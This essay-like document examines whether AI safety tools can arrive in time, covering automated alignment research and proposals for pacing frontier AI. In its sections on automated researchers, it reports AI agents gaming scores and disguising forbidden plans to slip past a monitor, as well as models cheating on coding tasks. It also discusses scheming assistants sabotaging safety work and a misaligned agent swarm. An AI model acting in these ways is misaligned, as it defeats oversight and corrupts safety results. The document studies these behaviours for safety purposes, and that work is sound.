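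Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim than any of them. He argues that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible, so the tools will never arrive however long people wait. He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
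- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so it can't follow the order. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions and people have no control. The other two kinds of control trade some safety for some control, and he says they guarantee neither.

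The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person could give. This is harmless, because a machine that answers "I can't make sense of that" and still shuts down when told to is controllable enough. The trade-off is more serious, because a system that follows malicious orders is unsafe and one that overrules them is partly outside human control. But people manage that trade-off by degrees in other technologies. Yampolskiy replies that when extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". This seems wrong, because cutting the chance of extinction from 20% to 1% would be an enormous gain.

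Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from Paul Christiano, who thinks the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence of impossibility. In Christiano's experience, people usually either solve a cleanly stated problem about algorithms within ten years or prove that it has no solution. Even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help everyone agree not to build the dangerous system.

### Control rods, aircraft and the internet

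Safety tools have sometimes been ready on time. The first nuclear reactor already had control rods when Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the physicists pulled out a cadmium-coated rod a little at a time and measured the reaction after each step. They could stop it by pushing the rods back in. They knew to watch the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and that the reaction would run away if this number rose too far above one. They also knew that a small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for people to respond.

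This case counts against the premise about competition. Fermi's team built the control rods even though it believed it was racing Germany, because a reactor that nobody can control is no use to its builders. The comparison suits the parts of AI safety that a product needs in order to work, such as following ordinary instructions, but it fits the rest of alignment poorly. AI developers have no theory they can use to work out which quantity to monitor, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Even with a good theory, having control rods early did not guarantee safety. At Chernobyl in 1986, a design flaw meant that lowering the rods at first made the reaction stronger.

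Aviation became very safe even though its rules came late. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the US had no federal law on air safety until 1926. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. According to Tegmark, a jet engine must now fail less than once per million hours to be approved. Commercial incentives helped, since the young industry lobbied for the 1926 law because it believed frightened passengers wouldn't buy tickets.

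Aircraft are a good comparison for AI failures that stay small enough to study. Investigators could examine the wreckage, and manufacturers could fix the next aeroplane, much as AI companies tightened their test environments after the 2026 incidents. But this method works only if most people survive the failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. It also needs time. Aviation took 23 years to get its first federal law, while a new AI model may be out of date within months.

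The internet most resembles AI in how its safety tools fell behind. Its early designers built it mainly for researchers who trusted one another, and left most security for later. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Soon afterwards, the US government funded the first emergency response team for such attacks. Encryption for web pages became available in the mid-1990s, but most page visits were unencrypted until about 2017.

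By then, billions of people and machines depended on the older design, so changing it was slow and costly, as Collingridge would have predicted. Companies had also earned more by growing than by being secure. Attackers look for whatever the defenders missed, as do people trying to get past an AI model's safeguards. The comparison is weaker on recovery. After the worm, administrators could disconnect, clean and restart their machines, but no company can recall a model's weights once it has published them. None of these cases can show whether a failure with AI might be final, because precedents come only from disasters that somebody survived.

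## Using AI systems to do safety research

If safety tools arrive late because people work slowly, AI systems could do the safety research instead. A company can run many copies of a model day and night, and can upgrade them all at once when it has a better model. But the same systems also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so this works only if they speed up safety research more.

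### The ratio of the two speed-ups

Suppose that safety tools need 60 months of work at today's rate, and that dangerous capability is 36 months away at today's rate. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If AI makes safety research *s* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast, the tools take 60/*s* months and the danger arrives in 36/*c* months. The tools are ready in time if

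$$\frac{60}{s} \le \frac{36}{c} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{s}{c} \ge \frac{60}{36} \approx 1.67$$

To leave any margin, safety research has to speed up more than 1.67 times as much as capability research, however large the speed-ups are.

| Capability speed-up | Safety speed-up | Danger arrives (months) | Tools ready (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
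| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 6 |

In the example, speeding up safety and capability research equally shortens the delay but never removes it. If both go ten times faster, the safety tools are only 2.4 months late, but capability advances as much in those months as it would in two years at today's rate.

The ratio is enough only if AI can speed up all of the safety work. Suppose that 12 of the 60 months are serial work that nothing can shorten. If capability research doubles in speed, the danger arrives in 18 months. The serial work takes 12 of those, so the other 48 months of work must be done in six, which is eight times as fast. If capability research triples in speed, the danger arrives in 12 months and the serial work takes all of them, so no speed-up of the rest is enough.

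### From Superalignment to present plans

*Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) made this proposal OpenAI's official plan. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its existing methods relied on people judging what a model did, and it expected people to be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would therefore build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

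People would still have to align that first automated researcher. The team planned to use AI to help people judge difficult work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside models. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power, reportedly gave it far less, and disbanded it in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One of his sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the promised share over the plan's four years, so it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

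Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total each year, because the promise was for a fifth of what the company had in 2023. If its computing power had grown 3.75-fold a year, in line with the industry trends described earlier, that fifth would have been about 5% of the total after one year and 1.4% after two. The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show whether the plan could have worked, since nobody carried it out.

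The fullest case for the proposal comes from Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. In *AI for AI safety*, he called for directing the labour of the most advanced AI systems towards safety in particular. His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help make AI more capable, and in the other they help people handle capable AI safely. He worries most that the capability loop will accelerate rapidly while safety work still depends on human labour, which is slow and scarce.

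Carlsmith takes up Leike's modest 2022 goal of aligning an AI researcher first. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning an AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that if people can align a superintelligence unaided, they can also build this less demanding system, which would help them finish sooner. If they can't align a superintelligence unaided, the system might make it possible. Building one doesn't mean handing everything over to AI, because people could keep checking its work.

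He thinks this has "a real shot" but could fail if people can't judge the research, if the AI undermines it, or if the work doesn't get enough time, data, staff or computing power.

The companies' present plans are similar. Leike now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he still hopes to build an AI researcher of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their best models already contribute to their own development. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though that target covers AI research in general.

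Anthropic told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and complying with jailbreaks. For each fault, the procedure was as follows:

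1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.
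5. The agents share their scores and code, then try again.

On each test, the program measures the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model's safety score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly harm the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

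The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one test to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so people have to supply several good tests of a fault before agents can do much to reduce it.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

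The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not see their results and revise, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of two points, the top one would typically look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and conclude only that agents can cheaply find promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

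A smaller experiment came closer to what the companies want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version of Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise Opus 4.8's score on this same kind of audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that its version was nearly as safe overall as the released one.

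Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents these results as a step towards letting safety research keep pace. The paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is the safer reading. The results don't cover faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

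Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

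Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. But the scores were so low that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. A second run of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

Weak evidence also suggests that models' judgement about safety research isn't improving with general ability. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that newer models do worse on TASTE, Anthropic's test of taste in safety research, once a shortcut that gives away answers is removed. He notes that the test may partly measure whether a model shares its makers' research philosophy.

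Opus 4.8 did the work in both main studies, so the difference in results comes mostly from the tasks. The model did well when the goal was to raise a numerical score but badly when it had to decide which questions were worth investigating.

### How fast capability research is speeding up

Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does don't show how much faster research has become. The company reported that AI led 26% of the work in August. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but writing code is only part of research. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is closer to the speedup used in the model above, though it is very uncertain. In the example, if capability research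 became twice as fast, safety research would have to become 3.3 times as fast. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for safety research, so the ratio between the two speedups is unknown.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably didn't meet it. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. According to UA.News, Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the filing that AI could speed up development faster than the company can build and test safety measures, and admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations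 promptly.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. In July it had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the model doesn't mention this.

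Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *x* times as fast, but the next doubling needs *y* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *y*/*x* times as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating only if *x* is greater than *y*. If *x* is 1.5 and *y* is 1.3, a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of about 10 and 9 months. If the values are swapped, the next two doublings take about 14 and 16 months.

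In the first case, the formula gives infinite growth in a finite time. Real systems run into limits long before that, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when such limits will take hold. Many forecasts of explosive progress, including those by Kokotajlo's group and by Cunningham and colleagues, assume that AI will soon do AI research itself. The two rejected papers are evidence against this happening soon, though only for models available in mid-2026. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Its tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months.

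### Safety results are harder to check

Capability researchers can often tell quickly whether they have succeeded, because the code runs or a score goes up. Safety researchers can't test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal activity, and must judge how much those signs show. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that relying on these judgments could lead people to release a dangerous system with a convincing safety assessment, even if none of the AI systems doing the research tried to deceive them.

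Some researchers expect errors in research done by AI systems to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a secret test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

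Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Suppose that three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But suppose half of each study's risk comes from one shared assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would mislead all three if it were. Then the chance that all three are wrong is about 5%. Someone who treated the errors as independent would underestimate the risk fiftyfold, even though each study had stated its own uncertainty correctly.

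In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments from conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects companies to automate the experiments anyway, because these need much the same skills as capability research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because progress is difficult to verify. Agents that optimise for poor measures could even produce a less aligned model than developers would by following their best guess. He therefore recommends working on what automated experiments will lack, particularly better measures.

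Carlsmith replies that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments have let people tell good work from bad fairly reliably. Automated researchers could do much of this work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, people could train an AI on the easiest problems and see how well it does on harder ones that they can still check. The result would help them decide whether to trust it on problems too hard to check. He adds that capability research also needs judgement, so companies have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate it.

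A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that capability research has a final test in the outside world, such as revenue, while alignment has only fallible human judgement. The commenter adds that a failed training run wastes money and time but people can try again, whereas they may not be able to after a failed safety assessment. Carlsmith largely accepts this last point.

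The objection seems right about the direction of the difference, but nobody knows its size. The agents in the case studies were doing ordinary AI research and still failed because they lacked judgement, so the same weakness also holds back capability research. If companies fix it with methods that work only where results are easy to verify, the ratio will shift in favour of capability research.

### The assistants may be misaligned

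An AI that secretly pursued its own aims could sabotage safety research or withhold its best work. This risk recurs with each generation, because one model helps people decide whether to trust its successor. If each decision has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%.

Current models are not fully trustworthy, even without secret aims. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because admitting a fault can reduce their reward.

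In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Some wrote training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of this affected the methods the study reported. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring.

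Carlsmith offers three replies. AI systems good enough to match human experts might not scheme. If they do, people might detect or prevent it. Failing that, people might still get useful work from a schemer by checking everything it produces, though he calls this option "quite scary". All three are easier to achieve with a system about as good as a human expert than with a superintelligence, so he wants to start there. The third reply depends on being able to check the work, so it is weakest in the conceptual research where people most need help.

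### The useful period may be short

Automated safety research helps most in the period after AI becomes good enough to do it and before AI becomes dangerous enough that people need the results. Carlsmith thinks there will probably be such a period. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. But the period might be brief, and a company could spend most of it making its models more capable.

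In the numerical example, starting automated safety research later means it has to go faster. If capability research immediately triples in speed, the danger arrives in 12 months. Automated safety research that also starts immediately must go five times as fast as today's to finish 60 months' work in that time. If people need six months before they can trust it, they will have done only six months' work by then, and the remaining 54 must fit into six months, which requires a ninefold speed-up.

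This research may also slow down as the problems get harder. In the Anthropic study, agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each idea would require many long runs. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

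Companies can change the ratio of safety progress to capability progress by deciding how to use their chips. If automated research progresses in proportion to its computing power, a company that raises safety's share from 5% to 20% makes safety research four times as fast and slows capability research by about a sixth, so the ratio rises 4.75-fold. Diminishing returns would reduce the gain, but even half that increase would exceed the 1.67 in the example. Extra chips also do little to speed up experiments that take a long time to run. OpenAI's broken promise shows how easily a company can fail to shift its chips to safety. Carlsmith considers restraint on capability extremely important as well.

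## Slowing capability work to give safety research time

Companies can also give safety tools more time by slowing capability research, which people in the industry call "pacing". In the earlier example, if AI triples the speed of both kinds of research, the tools are ready eight months after the danger arrives. Delaying the danger by eight months would close the gap if safety research kept its speed.

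In the summer of 2026, employees of every US frontier AI company signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow this development, a more modest request than asking them to slow it now.

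In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He thought that a swarm of agents just as misaligned as the one behind it, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

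Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study the behaviour itself. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment.

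He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
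3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

### Proposals for pacing

The AI Futures Project had published more specific options in August in *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as moderating when a country, or the world, develops AI above a given level of capability. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises the four options and adds what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

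| Option | The group's example | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computing power |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
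| Limit on risk | A 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
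3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone uses it to improve later models.
5. Companies must meet safety and security standards that rise with capability before they go further.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

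The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It agreed that the proposals were a step in the right direction but argued that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. A slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

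Lifland also estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement in models from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that Amodei's waiting period alone would add much less time than his extra year or two. An agency could lengthen the wait, and his fifth principle might add more time.

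Others disagree about what to slow. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that companies should keep developing AI quickly and slow only its release, as drug companies test new compounds before pharmacies sell them. That would help against misuse by customers but would do less against loss of control, because the agents in the Hugging Face hack were still being tested and a check before release would have come too late. At the other extreme, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

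### How productive safety research has to be

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much protection a year of safety research provides, and Gan's model shows how much depends on the answer. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take 18 months at full speed. Gan imagines a regulator who promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second promise limits development to 30 months. It reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

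The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its *hazard* at any given time is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$ that control is lost. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

Gan divides the hazard into two kinds, following Bostrom (2014). *State hazard* comes from people using a model that is already dangerous, so it grows the longer the model stays in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen yet. It grows with every gain in capability, however fast the gain comes. Slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless people use the time to learn something.

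What they learn enters the model as a stock of safety knowledge, *S*:

$$\lambda = (h + kv)\,e^{-S}$$

Here *λ* is the hazard, *h* is the state hazard without safety knowledge, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. Gan measures *S* by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves both kinds of hazard, for the current model and for every later one.

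One can then work out how long the safety research must take:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which disaster would typically come within about 11 days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. *S* must therefore reach ln(2.82/0.0492), or about 4.05. Dividing by 0.69 gives 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, *S* grows by 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
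4. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 allowed.
5. If research is less productive, the time grows in proportion. It reaches 30 months when productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

If productivity is below 0.57, no policy lets a company keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for instance, the safety research alone would take over 34 months. A productivity of 0.57 isn't enough either, because the company would have to spend all 30 months on safety research and would have no computing power left to develop the model.

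The same arithmetic helps explain the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. If safety research is as productive as assumed, two years of nothing else would cut later hazards almost 300-fold. If it is a quarter as productive, the same two years would cut them only about fourfold. Nobody knows how productive it would be, so a year or two could be ample or nowhere near enough.

### Learning first and developing later

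Gan offers a policy that does keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves capability at the Automated Coder level. It then follows its original development path a year late.

This works because the company gains chips while it waits. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Capability research that would originally have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth at the same pace. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research for the remaining 18 months.

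At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it leaves 2%. The gain is so large because three-quarters of the total hazard on the full-speed path falls in the last three months, when capability is highest and rising fastest. Almost everything the company learns in the first year therefore comes in time to help.

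The ceiling alone protects much less than you might conclude from these figures. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy does better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the end.

### What the figures depend on

As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. His estimate of it comes from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed, and thought that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut it to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause in which safety research keeps its usual 5% share of computing power. To get from 75% to 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the assumed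 productivity would have been much lower.

Gan also assumes that putting all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. This allows for strongly diminishing returns, but it is still a guess. In his scenario, a one-year delay can reduce the risk to 2%. Lifland's reply suggests that the AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan used, would find this too hopeful, because the group thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years.

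Gan set the ceiling so that a company slowing down just enough to obey it would use exactly the allowed year at the assumed productivity. The ceiling is therefore not an independent standard of safety either, and the example was bound to work at that productivity. The example does show how far productivity can fall below that level before the promises fail.

The policy depends most on old safety knowledge still protecting new models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises over the period, the policy needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about alignment methods that developers can test only on weak systems. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the final model arrives, perhaps because that model can help align its successors. The policy further assumes that the company obeys the rules and that somebody can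 measure the hazard, which nobody can do at present.

Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that AI researchers' median answers in surveys were 5% to 10%. Using these lower figures instead of 75% would reduce the hazards and the matching ceiling together, so the required productivity would stay the same. It would, however, affect whether the delay is worthwhile.

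### Whether rivals would catch up

A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to one that doesn't. But the follower also slows once the leader stops, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods, learning from its published work, or training on its models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because 81% of the follower's initial progress came from the leader's work.

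ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. The article concludes that the US would lose part of its lead by pacing, but probably not all of it. If US companies held back finished models for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them. This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead, but it doesn't show that the US could slow down alone for the many years Lifland wants.

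A leader that slows down can also stay ahead and still make the world less safe. Gan's second paper adds a rival that develops AI without restraint. If the leader limits its own monthly risk, the chance that its models cause a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, ignoring the rival. But the chance that either country causes one rises from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the period, when both countries have highly capable systems, so the rival nearly catches up and adds its own danger.

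Rules that spread the delay more evenly do better. If the leader reserves 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, the combined chance falls to 41%. A 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers it to 29%. Both results assume that the first country to reach the final level makes the other's systems harmless. If the follower still finishes its own development, the chance of catastrophe is 86% with the reserved computing power and 94% with the pause, compared with 99% in an unrestrained race. On these figures, slowing down helps only a little unless the leader can make the follower's systems harmless after reaching the final level.

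### Waiting with existing models

A pause leaves existing models in use, and they may be dangerous too. In Gan's first model, a month of delay is worth taking if

$$mA > w$$

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002. The delay saves 0.117 of hazard, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

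After month 15.9 of the full-speed path, delaying capability work by a month with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less remaining hazard for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the slowdown would mostly prolong the danger.

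Stronger models may nevertheless make better research subjects, as Amodei's remark about bacteria implies. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which Gan cites, includes a multiphase model in which a later pause can be worth more for this reason. Gan tests the idea by assuming that research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2.

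The gain from waiting is small, though. In that version, the later pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, and an immediate pause cuts it by 44.8. A regulator who waits for the ideal moment risks missing it, because capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months. Unless research becomes far more productive than in this example, pausing somewhat too early seems a smaller mistake than pausing too late.

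Chips that accumulate during a pause create another problem, often called an overhang. When the pause ends, companies can use these chips to advance much faster than before. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could end in a very fast takeoff, and Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

In Gan's model, faster progress after an early pause helps because companies spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the extra exposure outweighs this benefit. But the model assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. That is hard to accept here, since the worry about an overhang is that a rapid series of stronger models would leave people no time to study each one. The policy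 of learning first avoids the problem by holding companies to the original pace after the wait. A regulator would have to keep enforcing that pace while companies had far more chips than they were allowed to use on capability.

### Postponed benefits

Amodei mentions the harm delay can do in his case for pacing. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, likewise warn that slowing AI could postpone new cures and abundant robotic labour.

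One reply is that people could keep using existing models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, customers would notice no change in their chatbots. Businesses and scientists would still find new uses for them. Semafor's *View* column similarly argues that present capabilities could support years of innovation and growth as companies build more data centres. This addresses the worry about stagnation but does not help patients who need a cure that only a stronger model would find.

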